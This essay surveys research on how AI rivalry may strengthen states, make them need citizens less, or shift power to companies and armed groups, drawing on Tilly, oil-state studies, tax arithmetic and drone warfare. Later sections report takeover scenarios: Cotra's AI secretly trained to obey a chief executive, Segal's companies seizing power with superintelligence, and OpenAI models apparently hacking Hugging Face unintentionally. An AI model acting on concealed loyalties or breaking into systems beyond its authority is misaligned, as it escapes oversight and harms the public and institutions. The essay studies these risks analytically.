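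The model probably understates how many countries would drop out of the competition. Its rulers can centralise one district at a time, whereas a frontier AI system requires a huge outlay before it is useful, so a small country could be perfectly cohesive and still be unable to afford one. On the other hand, nobody has measured how much compute helps to win a war, because no two compute-rich countries have fought each other. Even money gave the richer side only a moderate advantage in past wars.

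The model leaves out preventive war, because its rulers have already built their armies when they decide whether to fight and neither expects to be much stronger later. If AI keeps shifting the balance of power quickly, a country that is falling behind might attack first even when money matters a lot.

### Governments that are building AI capacity

*Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making* (Wang 2025), a study from the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, applies Tilly's idea to AI. Wang broadens the claim that war builds states to say that lasting outside pressure does. In Wang's account, leaders who believe their country is in a serious contest over AI agree to spend more and create new offices, and this strengthens the state.

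Wang distinguishes four capacities. Extractive capacity is the ability to draw money, data and other resources from society. Coercive capacity is the ability to direct companies and agencies by command, for example through export bans. Delivery capacity is the ability to provide public goods such as research networks and training. Informational capacity is the ability to collect and analyse the information a government needs to make good decisions.

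The study compares the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore, using official speeches, laws and strategies since 2017 and the institutions that followed them. It uses what John Stuart Mill called the method of agreement, in which a researcher takes cases that differ in most respects but share an outcome and looks for a common cause. Wang's ratings are:

| Capacity | United States | France | Brazil | Singapore |
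|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coercive | Very strong | Strong | Moderate | Strong |
| Extractive | Very strong | Strong | Moderate | Strong |
| Delivery | Very strong | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |
| Informational | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |

Wang concludes that the sharper the rivalry leaders perceive, the more they build. American officials name China as the opponent and have gone furthest. French leaders want independence from both giants without naming an enemy. President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in 2025 and helped arrange a partnership between the French company Mistral and Nvidia. Brazil has no threatening neighbour, and its government first linked AI to sovereignty in 2024, in a plan worth about $4 billion. Singapore's leaders describe AI as a matter of national survival, and it rates above France, although theories of small states would predict that it stays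 out of such contests.

Four cases like these can show that the mechanism is possible but not much more. Wang chose only countries that had strengthened their capacity, so the sample includes no country that felt the rivalry but failed to build capacity, or that built it without feeling the rivalry. Brazil is poorer than the other three, which could by itself explain its modest programme. The method is also partly circular, because one of Wang's three criteria for judging capacity is official statements that reflect leaders' perceptions of competition, and those perceptions are supposed to be what strengthens capacity.

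Wang counts the announced $500 billion Stargate project as American extractive capacity, but OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX are raising the money. A government that persuades companies to invest has influence, which is useful in a war, but it has not become better at collecting tax. Wang also lists the US National Security Commission on AI among the bodies that inform American policy, though it closed in 2021.

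Coercive measures such as the chip controls are the best evidence for the thesis, because the US government has actually used them. But the scale of chip smuggling shows that the government's reach is limited even here.

Governments have also started to invest in the industry and build their own computers. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, mostly by turning grants into shares. China set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan in early 2025. Britain opened Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with more than 5,000 Nvidia chips, and the European Union promised €20 billion towards a few very large AI data centres. These programmes are small next to private ones. Isambard-AI, for example, would add little to the computing power of Amazon or Google.

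Spending may be the wrong thing to measure. In *美中角逐超级智慧国力赛道* (2026), an October commentary in the Singaporean newspaper *Lianhe Zaobao* on the contest between the United States and China, Xiao Hongde proposes "super-intelligent state capacity" as a new measure of national strength. Xiao thinks the number of AI companies, models or chips a country has is only a starting point, and that the decisive factor is how well government organisations absorb the technology. A strong state, in this view, would combine AI, data, skilled people and its own bureaucracy in a continuous loop, in which it detects a problem, predicts how it will develop, simulates possible policies, carries one out, and corrects it when the results come in.

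Xiao argues that governments become strong by learning faster than their rivals, whereas Tilly's rulers became strong by getting more out of their subjects. Xiao doesn't test this argument, and Gennaioli and Voth's account of Ming China suggests a difficulty with it. Local offices there often sent in old tax reports as new returns, so the central government didn't know what it could collect. An AI system that relied on such reports would make wrong predictions. Xiao says the best sign of a wise state is that it corrects its mistakes quickly, but this depends on officials being willing to report them.

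### Wars that left weak states behind

Tilly developed the theory from European cases, and it fits other regions poorly. In *Blood and Debt* (2002), the sociologist Miguel Centeno argued that the wars of nineteenth-century Latin America did not produce strong states because governments paid for the wars by borrowing abroad and taxing goods at ports, neither of which required officials throughout the country. Elites were often too divided to support anything more ambitious. Nearly all the new republics had defaulted on their foreign loans by the end of the 1820s.

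Winning a war didn't necessarily strengthen a state either. Chile defeated Peru and Bolivia in the War of the Pacific, which began in 1879, and gained deserts rich in nitrate, a valuable fertiliser. Its government taxed nitrate exports and cut taxes at home. The war made Chile richer and larger, but it gave the government less reason to maintain the tax administration that Tilly's argument is about.

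In *States and Power in Africa* (2000), the political scientist Jeffrey Herbst argues that precolonial rulers in much of Africa rarely fought to hold territory because they had plenty of land and few people. After independence, African governments mostly accepted the colonial borders. A government that lost control of its countryside didn't lose it to a neighbour, so it had little reason to build the roads and offices needed to govern the area. Civil wars certainly damaged African states, but Herbst traces their weakness to the absence of the wars of conquest on which Tilly's mechanism depends.

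Both cases suggest that rivalry builds capacity only if a government has no easier way to get what it needs. Governments can usually rent AI, which is easier than building their own. A ministry that buys access to an American model gets the service at once, without hiring anybody who understands it. Like a Latin American government borrowing in London, it meets its immediate need but builds little capacity and becomes dependent on the supplier.

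### Trade and city wealth

Other scholars also doubt that war explains how European states developed. *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (Abramson 2016) tracked every European state from 1100 to 1790, including the small ones that studies of great powers omit. It counted a territory as a state if it was free of foreign occupation, could tax, and had its own executive. If expensive warfare favoured large states, small ones should have become rare after 1500, but Abramson found that the typical state stayed small and that small states were more likely to survive than large ones.

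Abramson argues that before mass conscription anyone with money could hire an army. In the fifteenth century Venice took in 60 percent more revenue than France and more than twice as much as England. Abramson builds on the political scientist Hendrik Spruyt, who traced different kinds of state to the alliances that formed as trade revived. Rich towns could force princes to respect their rights and often became independent, while large territorial states formed where towns were few and weak.

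Causation could run the other way, because good government might attract merchants. To deal with this, Abramson used random changes in climate that made some regions better at growing cereals and so at feeding towns. Regions where the climate favoured towns later had more and smaller states.

This is strong evidence about the typical state but weaker evidence about the great powers, because hundreds of tiny states can survive while France, Prussia and Russia gain territory. Abramson measured states' size and survival, not which states gained land from which wars, so this is an indirect test of Tilly's argument. The data also stop just before the worst period for small states. Napoleon ended the Venetian republic in 1797 and eliminated most of the small German states within the next decade.

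Abramson agrees with Gennaioli and Voth that money bought military force, but disagrees with them about who had the money. Karaman and Pamuk (2013) partly reconcile the two views by finding that the effect of war depended on how a country's economy and political system fitted together. Authoritarian governments in urban economies tended to do badly in war, and so did representative governments in rural ones. So there was more than one way to build a strong state, and copying a successful neighbour could be a mistake.

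Abramson's account suggests a more hopeful future for small, rich countries. If military power comes to depend on compute, Singapore or the United Arab Emirates could buy compute as Venice hired soldiers. But Venice could choose among many competing mercenary captains, whereas buyers of the best AI chips depend on TSMC and often on US government approval. These countries would therefore keep their military power only as long as a great power allowed it.

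### Rivalry without war

Great powers fought each other in about 95 percent of the years between 1500 and 1700, but the United States and China have not fought since the Korean War. Whether their rivalry can still strengthen states depends on which part of Tilly's argument explains why earlier rivalries did.

If rivalry strengthens states through the danger of losing a war, the effect should be small when war is unlikely. In the example above, with money's weight at 1.0, a one-half chance of war led the cohesive state to raise 25 percent more revenue than it would in peace. With a one-in-ten chance, the increase is only 3 percent, and the gap between cohesive and divided states returns almost to its peacetime size. Nuclear weapons may therefore weaken the incentive to build state capacity as well as the temptation to attack.

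Weak states are also rarely eliminated now. As Abramson notes, legal recognition by other governments became decisive for survival only in the 1960s, when many countries with weak governments gained independence. Recognition preserved Somalia as a state after its government collapsed. Rulers who fail at AI may lose influence, but their states will probably survive, at least while recognition still protects weak states.

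Fear and imitation can still have some effect when rivals don't fight each other directly. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, and within a year the United States had created NASA and the research agency that later funded the forerunner of the internet. But the broad American income tax that paid for the Cold War dates from the Second World War. About 4 million Americans owed income tax in 1939, and more than 40 million did in 1945. Cold War rivalry only helped to keep that system in place. The Soviet state collapsed after four decades of the same rivalry.

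States that imitate others without facing a threat can also end up with capacity that exists only on paper. Brazil published its first AI strategy in 2021, after some of its neighbours. Critics whom Wang cites called it a passive copy of global trends, with few means of putting it into practice.

The United States is an even harder case for this view. The Internal Revenue Service, which collects federal taxes, lost about a quarter of its staff in the first five months of 2025, while US officials were calling China their most dangerous competitor. The kings in Tilly's account could not have risked this. A modern government can borrow for years before weak tax collection weakens its military, so rivalry disciplines it slowly, if at all.

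A defender of the strengthening view could reply that staff numbers no longer measure a state's capacity, because AI will do much of the work of checking tax returns and finding evasion. That may well be right, but it would also change Tilly's argument, in which war strengthened European states by forcing rulers to recruit and organise large numbers of people. A government that can use machines to do the work would need far fewer people.

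## The view that states will need their citizens less

A government that could collect taxes, fight wars and run its offices with machines would have less reason to care whether its people were healthy, educated or content. Several writers who accept that AI may strengthen states worry about this. They think governments came to serve their people partly because they needed them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Tilly similarly argued that European rulers gave rights to the people whose money and service they wanted. If rivalry now pushes governments to replace people with AI in all these roles, people will lose the bargaining power that came with them.

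### Revenue, security and law

People influence a state by voting, protesting or going to court, but the state also depends on them to function. Even a dictator needs police officers who turn up for work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this dependence may do more than elections to keep governments responsive, and that people overlook it because no state has ever existed without it.

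Most governments now collect more tax when their citizens do well. Schooling helps children become adults who earn money and pay tax, so governments have a financial reason to fund it, whether or not they care about children. If AI systems did most of the work, more of the tax would come from the profits of the companies that ran them. Schools would then bring in little money, and a government might prefer to spend on power stations and chips.

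Soldiers and police restrain a government because they come from the population it rules. If the government mistreats that population badly enough, they may overthrow it or let others do so. They can also refuse particular orders. In August 1991, a coup by hardline Soviet leaders collapsed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building in Moscow. Leaders with enough armed drones would not have needed those troops. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI surveillance to detect unrest early enough for a government to stop it.

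Officials and judges use some discretion when they apply the law. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI systems that drafted and interpreted laws would remove this human judgement and make the law too complicated for people to use without AI. This is the least convincing part of their case, because the same technology could explain the law to people who can't afford a lawyer.

Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons for governments to adopt AI: rivalry with other states, lower costs and tighter control. A state that relied on people for its defence or economic policy could fall behind one that handed more of this work to AI. Their argument doesn't strictly depend on rivalry, since any government would like officials who cost less and never strike. But rivalry makes it harder for a government to adopt AI slowly, because doing so might endanger its security.

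Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would solve an economic problem but make a political one worse. The state could withhold a great deal from people who live on its payments, and they would have little to withhold in return. Elections might continue but matter less, because voters would have lost their other means of pressure.

### The comparison with oil states

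Some governments already get much of their revenue without taxing their people's work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most of them depend on oil. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that AI able to replace human workers would put other governments in a similar position.

Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies invest in people who earn them money or could remove them from power. Countries with valuable minerals need their people's earnings less and tend to have slower growth and more poverty, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil runs out, so even Saudi Arabia has a reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people to staff its army and ministries. AI would keep improving and could do those jobs too.

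Drago and Laine give rivalry a larger part in their argument than Kulveit and colleagues do. They draw on *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), in which McInnes and colleagues argue, much as Waltz did, that competition limits how states can organise their societies. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so they gave power to a small elite of chariot warriors. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of infantry, and inequality fell. Industry later favoured states that had educated workers and efficient markets. Drago and Laine fear that AI will favour states that spend little on their people. A government that taxed its AI companies to pay for a basic income might then fall behind a rival that didn't.

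The Cold War is some evidence against this view. Western governments built large welfare states while competing with a Soviet Union that spent a much larger share of its income on its military, and it was the Soviet Union that collapsed. Drago and Laine could reply that Western welfare spending kept workers healthy and skilled, and so paid for itself. If so, we can learn little from the Cold War about a contest in which most workers are no longer productive enough for such spending to pay for itself.

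It is also unclear which kind of society AI will favour. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has suggested that authoritarian states may have an advantage because they already collect so much data on their populations. So far, though, the United States has kept the lead in frontier AI.

### Where the taxes would come from

Suppose a company spends €60,000 a year to employ a worker who is single and earns the average wage. In 2025, taxes and social contributions, minus cash benefits, took an average of 35.1 percent of the cost of employing such a worker in the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, according to The Irish Times' *Taxes on wages hit 10-year high across OECD countries* (2026). That comes to about €21,000. If the company replaces the worker with an AI service that costs €10,000 a year, its profit rises by €50,000. At a corporate tax rate of 24 percent, roughly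 the OECD average, the government gets €12,000 of this. It therefore loses about €9,000 a year, before paying any unemployment benefit.

A similar calculation for a whole country requires the share of tax revenue that comes from wages. In OECD countries, personal income tax supplied 23.7 percent of tax revenue in 2023, according to Accounting Times' *Labour taxes leading a boost in OECD revenues*, and social insurance contributions supply 25.2 percent, according to Tax Foundation's *OECD Tax Revenue by Country, 2024*. People also pay income tax on dividends, rent and other income, but if four-fifths of income tax comes from wages, then wages directly supply about 44 percent of all tax revenue. Corporate tax supplies 11.9 percent, according to the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025), and adding the remaining income tax brings this to about 17 percent. The rest comes mostly from taxes on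 consumption.

Total tax revenue averaged 34.1 percent of GDP in 2024, the highest level the OECD has recorded. Suppose workers receive 60 percent of national income and owners of capital 40 percent, close to the long-run American division that Kulveit and colleagues report. The average tax rate is then about 25 percent on wages and about 14 percent on capital income. The table shows what happens if labour's share falls while these rates, the size of the economy and the revenue from other taxes stay the same.

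| Labour's share of income | Wage taxes (% of GDP) | Taxes on capital income (% of GDP) | All taxes (% of GDP) | Wage taxes as share of revenue | Tax rate on capital income that would keep revenue at 34.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15.1 | 5.7 | 34.1 | 44% | 14% |
| 50% | 12.5 | 7.1 | 33.0 | 38% | 16% |
| 30% | 7.5 | 9.9 | 30.8 | 24% | 19% |
| 6% | 1.5 | 13.3 | 28.2 | 5% | 20% |

If labour's share of income halves, the government loses about a tenth of its revenue. The share of revenue raised directly from wages falls from 44 to 24 percent, and the share from capital rises from 17 to 32 percent. Raising the tax rate on capital income from 14 to 19 percent would recover the loss, as would economic growth of 11 percent, so automation on this scale need not bankrupt a government.

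Drago and Laine suggest watching for when rich countries' budgets begin to look like those of resource states. They put oil at about 30 percent of Norway's state revenue and mining at about a third of the Democratic Republic of Congo's. By that test, the country in the example would have the resource curse once labour's share fell to 30 percent. But Norway's people are among the best off in the world and Congo's are among the poorest, so the source of a government's revenue isn't enough to predict how it will treat its people.

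The calculation may be too optimistic. Consumption taxes would bring in less if people without wages spent less and the owners of AI companies reinvested their profits. Capital also moves abroad more easily than workers do, and a country that rents its AI from American companies may be able to tax little of their profit. Rivalry could make governments reluctant to tax the industry at all. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a scenario in which geopolitical competition leads governments to create separate rules to speed up AI development, though he considers the worst outcomes unlikely.

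Tax statistics don't yet show rich countries relying less on wages for revenue. Between 2023 and 2024, revenue from personal income tax rose in 28 of the 36 countries for which the OECD (2025) had data, and social contributions rose as a share of GDP in 26. Across 135 jurisdictions, corporate tax grew from 12.3 percent of revenue in 2000 to 17.3 percent in 2023, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue* (2026). AI can't explain most of that rise, since it began in 2000.

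### What oil has done to governments

Political scientists disagree about how much oil harms democracy. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth was associated with authoritarian government, and hundreds of studies followed. Scholars have also linked oil to weak bureaucracies, civil war and slow growth, according to Smith and Waldner's review of the field, *Rethinking the Resource Curse*. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that most of this work compared countries with one another. They instead followed individual countries over many decades and found that growing dependence on oil did not make them more authoritarian. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and began keeping most of the profits.

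Ross and Andersen argue that oil affects politics when the government itself controls the income. If they are right, income from AI might affect US politics less for now, because the US government doesn't own the leading AI companies.

The institutions a country had before it found oil also seem to matter. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but those that were already quite democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy with an efficient, fairly honest civil service for decades when it found oil in 1969. Its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. In a model described by Princeton University, regions within a country are also more likely to avoid the resource curse if they already had more education and social trust. But in that model a shock can still push a healthy economy into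 dependence on its resources, and the economy may not recover when conditions improve.

Autocracies also differ from one another. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per head between 1995 and 2014, and each had had the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, the political scientists who compared the two countries, think rulers spend oil money on the public when they face a serious threat of revolt. Drago and Laine accept this but expect AI surveillance and armed drones to make revolt hopeless, which would remove rulers' reason to spend it that way.

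The small Gulf monarchies are harder to reconcile with the idea that governments look after the people whose work they need. Foreign workers make up almost nine-tenths of the population in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and do most of the work, but they have few rights. The governments give citizens, whose labour they need far less, secure jobs and generous benefits. This may be partly because there are few enough citizens to support cheaply, which would not be true in China or the United States.

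This evidence suggests that government revenue from sources other than workers tends to preserve the kind of government a country already has. The danger for established democracies is therefore probably smaller than the comparison with Congo implies. In autocracies such as China, pressure to share power may never build up. But no oil state has automated its army and civil service, so their experience can't show what would happen if a government needed almost no one.

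### Armies without conscripts

Governments already need fewer of their citizens as soldiers than they once did. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage used data on the size of the armed forces of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Armies grew enormously in the nineteenth century, when railways made it possible to move and supply millions of men. They shrank in the late twentieth century, when missiles and precision weapons made large armies less useful by letting states destroy targets from a distance. The study found little evidence that the French Revolution, which historians often credit with inventing the mass army, had much effect on the share of the population that states mobilised.

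This supports the claim that technology determines how many people a state needs, but offers less support for the claim that people lose their rights once the state stops needing them. Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, but neither took away anyone's vote, and social spending in rich countries kept rising. Drago and Laine might have predicted one change, the fall in top tax rates. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Scheve and Stasavage argued that governments taxed high incomes heavily during the world wars because it seemed unfair to conscript the poor and not the wealth of the rich, and that this argument lost force as mass warfare faded. The top rate of American income tax fell from 94 percent in 1944 to 28 percent in 1988. Even so, citizens were still workers and taxpayers throughout this period, while advanced AI could take away their roles as soldiers, workers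 and taxpayers at once.

An essay in Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that armies of musketeers needed public support for war, and that uncrewed weapons would weaken that link by sparing the public most of the casualties. Severini (2026), in *War by Other Means*, sees power moving from citizens to companies. His example is an attack near the Ukrainian town of Lyptsi in December 2024, when a Ukrainian brigade overran Russian positions, cleared mines and set up a defensive perimeter using only remotely controlled armed ground vehicles and aerial drones, with no Ukrainian on the battlefield.

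Russia and Ukraine are both technologically capable, but their war has required large numbers of both drones and people. In April 2024 Ukraine lowered the minimum age for mobilisation from 27 to 25 because it was short of men. That autumn North Korea sent thousands of troops to fight for Russia. Drones kill many of the soldiers near the front, but infantry still have to hold the ground, and drone units need their own pilots and mechanics.

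Russia's recruitment gives the oil comparison some support. When the government called up 300,000 reservists in September 2022, hundreds of thousands of people left the country. The government has since relied mainly on volunteers, and in July 2024 it doubled its national signing bonus to 400,000 roubles. Oil and gas supplied about 30 percent of federal budget revenue that year. This income has helped the government fight a long war without another unpopular call-up.

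### The corridor between despotism and disorder

A state that no longer needed its people could become despotic, but a state can also be too weak to protect them. In *The Narrow Corridor*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2019) argue that liberty requires both a strong state and a society organised well enough to control it. People suffer from violence when the state is too weak, as Syrians did after 2011 when their government lost control of much of the country, and from despotism when society is too weak to control the state. They call the space between these dangers a corridor, and argue that a country stays free only as long as state and society keep pace with each other.

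*The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2017) models a contest in which rulers and the rest of society repeatedly choose how much to invest in their own strength, and their relative strength decides how they share the country's income. If they are evenly matched, both invest heavily, because a little more strength can decide which side comes out ahead. If one is far ahead, the other gives up, and the stronger side then has less reason to invest as well. Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to explain why Prussia became despotic, Montenegro stayed weak and Switzerland developed a capable state with an equally capable society, although the three started with fairly small differences.

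In the model, a despotic state ends up with less capacity than a balanced one, so a government that crushed its society might eventually lose to one that didn't. A foreign threat can turn a weak state into a balanced one or a balanced state into a despotic one, depending on where the country starts. AI would make the despotic result more likely if it reduced the cost of surveillance and made labour strikes pointless. It might also undo the advantage of balanced states, since a despotic government with a strong foreign rival would have a reason to keep investing in its capacity even if its people had given up resisting it.

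In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) apply the corridor to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or beats most skilled adults at a wide range of mental work. They think AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side.

States could become more despotic by using AI to watch every camera feed and punish every minor offence. Many laws are tolerable only because officials don't enforce them fully. In 2022, for example, American regulators made Tesla recall driving software that rolled slowly through empty junctions without stopping, as human drivers often do. Software makes each such offence visible, and AI could do the same for people. If AI agents also replaced officials, a few people at the top could control whole agencies. AI might instead weaken states by spreading faster among private groups than in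 government. It could help those groups hide their money and activities until the state could no longer govern them.

Bullock and colleagues say little about rivalry. They say in one sentence that competition between states can amplify these shifts, and elsewhere that democracies should stay ahead of authoritarian states in using AGI. They don't say which way rivalry pushes a country, or what a democracy should do if the quickest way to stay ahead is to adopt the methods they warn against. Rivalry could plausibly push in both directions. Governments that fear a foreign power have a reason to automate their police and intelligence services, while Chinese companies that compete for users abroad publish open-weight models, which give private groups everywhere more capable AI.

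Nobody can yet say how close a particular country is to leaving the corridor. In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, Songhori (2026) had AI models score state and social power in twelve countries, decade by decade. The average scores put the United States, Britain and France inside the corridor, and China and Iran on the despotic side. But for most countries, the models' scores for changes in state power barely correlated with an established index by human experts, partly because that index measures only control of territory. The models were probably also trained on the index, so even agreement would be weak evidence that the scores are right.

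### Votes, courts and loyal elites

Pensioners are perhaps the best counterexample to the claim that people need to be useful to be looked after. Most of them neither work nor fight, but democratic governments spend more on them than on almost any other group, and politicians who try to cut pensions often lose elections. If everyone lived as pensioners do now, voters could presumably still demand a share of the country's income. Kulveit and colleagues might answer that today's pensioners live in states that still depend on workers, many of whom support pensions because they expect to retire. Even so, pensioners show that votes can protect people whose labour the state no longer uses.

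The disagreement is partly about why people got the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson say British women won it by organising, through civil disobedience, prison and hunger strikes. But Britain first let women vote in national elections in 1918, after a war in which they had filled jobs in factories and offices, so one could also argue that the government had come to need them. If organisation was decisive, people without jobs could still defend their rights, and would have more time to do it. But those rights are less secure than they look if people got them mainly because the government needed their work.

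Courts can also restrain a government that doesn't need its people's taxes. Constitutional rights don't depend on having a job, and judges can enforce them for anyone who sues. But courts rely on officials to carry out their rulings. Today an official can refuse an unlawful order or tell a journalist about it. AI agents that replaced these officials would follow whatever rules their developers and controllers had given them. The agents might refuse unlawful orders more reliably than people do if legislators required this before the agents took over.

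The last reply is that every ruler needs loyal subordinates, and AI wouldn't completely remove this need. Someone has to run the data centres and command the drones, and these people could turn against the ruler. Drago and Laine are unsure whether AI would make coups easier. Fewer people would need to cooperate for an army to act, but its software could limit who may give it orders, and those limits might be harder to get around than human custom.

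But a ruler's need for loyal elites does not necessarily help everyone else. Equatorial Guinea's president has kept the loyalty of a small circle for decades by sharing the oil money with it. Ordinary people gain more when competing elites need allies. In 1867 Britain's Conservatives, who wanted to outdo the Liberals, passed a reform that roughly doubled the number of voters. Factions in an authoritarian state with automated police would have much less reason to seek public support, because the public could do little to help them win.

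## The view that companies and armed groups take power from states

A government can replace its officials and soldiers with machines only if it controls the machines. Private companies own the strongest American models, and armed groups can get open-weight models and cheap attack drones. Some writers therefore expect AI to take power away from governments, either because companies will do a government's work better than it can or because armed groups will stop it from doing that work. The American government's disputes with its leading AI companies during much of 2026 provide some evidence on the forecast about companies.

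### Governments that fall behind

In the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), the economist Samuel Hammond described a future in which AI advances quickly and the American government barely changes. Hammond, who later co-wrote the paper that applied the narrow corridor to AGI, thinks institutions depend on how hard it is for people to find one another, make agreements, check that others keep them and punish those who don't. City commissions license taxi drivers and federal inspectors visit farms partly because customers can't do this checking themselves. If AI makes checking easy, companies can sell the same assurance, often in a better form, and people gradually stop using the public version.

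Hammond's small-scale example is ride-hailing. Customer ratings and tracking served much of the purpose of taxi licences, and by Hammond's figures taxis fell from about 90 percent of New York trips to about 10 percent in five years. But the city kept its authority over the new companies. It licenses their drivers, and in 2018 it capped the number of their cars and set minimum pay. Hammond also points to airports, where travellers accept searches and face scans as a condition of entry. But American airport security moved from companies to the state, when the federal government took over passenger screening from private contractors after the attacks of September 2001.

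In Hammond's scenario, AI does much of the office work by about 2030. Over the next few years income shifts from wages to capital, AI tax advisers make finances harder to audit, and tax revenue falls. AI-written lawsuits flood the courts, so civil disputes move to private arbitration. By the late 2030s neighbourhoods buy their own surveillance drones, and the federal government depends on companies such as Amazon, Palantir and SpaceX for projects it once ran itself.

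On this view, there are three kinds of country after 2040: police states and Gulf-style monarchies, failed states, and open societies with strong digital governments like Estonia's. America would be a failed state without its patchwork of small self-governing areas. Strong states then use AI to conquer their failed neighbours.

Private providers therefore take over only where governments were too slow, and some governments end up stronger than before. The conquests are the least supported part of the scenario. No neighbour annexed Somalia after its government collapsed, and the Ethiopian troops who invaded in 2006 left in early 2009 without trying to keep any territory. Governing a hostile population is expensive, and the conquests depend on AI making it much cheaper.

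The period covered by Hammond's forecast, 2024 to 2027, is nearly over. He expected news media and Hollywood to be the first to turn against AI. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and Disney and Universal sued the image company Midjourney in June 2025. He expected online platforms to shut out bots, and in July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. His forecast that AI would soon make the vast majority of online content was probably too high. Graphite, a marketing firm, estimated in 2025 that AI wrote about half of new English-language web articles.

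He also thought that several weakly autonomous AIs would leak onto the internet and infect computers, much as the Morris worm did in 1988. In July 2026 OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone at OpenAI intending it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner. This comes close to the forecast, but the models broke into one company and did not spread from machine to machine.

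Hammond's predictions about governments were less accurate. He expected a worldwide rush to nationalise compute, but a few American companies still own most of it. He also expected the most powerful models to face government safety evaluations only between 2028 and 2031, but by June 2026 officials in Washington were deciding which models companies could release. That month a writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, which had published Hammond's essay, complained in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that a supposedly voluntary testing programme had become involuntary licensing. Hammond's complaint is nearly the opposite, since his scenario starts from a government that does too little.

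### A company that outgrows its government

In *The AI Balance of Power*, a 2026 essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Adam Segal argues that the leading AI companies have become geopolitical actors in their own right. Public money paid for much of the research behind nuclear weapons, space flight and the internet. In AI, by contrast, private investment exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the American government invested about $3.3 billion in non-defence research in the 2025 fiscal year. This comparison exaggerates the gap because it leaves out defence spending and counts private money for every kind of AI business, but even a much larger defence budget for AI would leave the companies far ahead.

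Segal worries most that companies understand their models better than regulators do, so a breakthrough could surprise a government. Companies could also set technical standards before governments do, or cut a weak state off from their models in a dispute over tax. Segal thinks that if companies built superintelligence, they could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power.

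In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a researcher who forecasts AI progress, explains how a company might take power from states. As AI gets better at hacking, fraud and guiding drones, Cotra argues, police forces and armies will need AI to protect people from AI. For now the best companies are only a few months apart, so a government can switch from one to another. But if AI begins to do most AI research, progress could become so fast that a few months' lead would be enormous.

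Suppose one company is three months ahead of the next and capability, on some fixed scale, grows tenfold each year. The leader is then about 1.8 times as capable. If AI researchers make progress ten times as fast, the same three-month lead makes it more than 300 times as capable. Other companies' models might then be useless for checking the leader's, and the government would have to rely on the leader's AI to defend itself against that same AI.

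According to Cotra, a company in this position could sell its AI to the police and the army after secretly training it to obey the company's chief executive, or keep the AI to itself and have it design weapons that threaten the American military. To prevent this, she suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with an outside body checking both. Keeping several companies level with one another is a more obvious remedy, but she thinks it would be hard to arrange and that a tighter race would leave less time for safety work.

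A reader named Linch replied that the government would more likely nationalise the companies, at least in part, and decide what values their AI has and when they may release it. That would prevent a private takeover but give the executive branch much of the power that Cotra doesn't want a company to have.

Cotra's scenario also requires the government to notice the danger too late. An AI company's data centres and staff are mostly within reach of the police, and the company needs electricity from a public grid, so a president who saw the danger in time could shut it down. Rivalry with China might make a president hesitate, because closing the best American company could give China the lead. But it also gives the government a strong reason to watch AI companies, since a foreign power might steal what they make.

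### Small groups with cheap drones

Stephen Sims expects the threat to come from much smaller groups. His article *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State*, in the spring 2026 issue of The New Atlantis, opens with two attacks. On June 1, 2025, Ukraine used drones smuggled deep into Russia in cargo trucks to hit bombers as far away as Siberia. An AI system trained on photographs of a retired bomber in a museum had learned to find the weakest points, often the fuel tanks in the wings. The drones flew by themselves at first, and human pilots then took over. Twelve days later, Israel launched explosive drones from inside Iran to destroy radars and missile sites just before its aircraft attacked.

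Sims argues that governments could once assume that bases and power stations far from the border were safe. If a truck driver can unknowingly deliver an attack to any of them, small groups with cheap AI-guided drones can do what used to take an army. In fragile countries, parts of the territory would become grey zones, where the state exists in name but no longer keeps order, and warlords or companies would take over. States in Europe, North America, Russia and parts of East Asia have the means to adapt. Sims expects them to do so by monitoring communications, hardening borders and keeping a profile of every person in the country. He agrees that this would amount to a police state.

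States carried out both of the attacks he opens with, and their intelligence services prepared them over a long time. Ukraine's president said that planning its attack took about a year and a half. The attacks show that a few people can do great damage deep inside a large country if a capable state trains and supplies them. They don't show that a militia could do the same, and neither attack changed who governed any territory.

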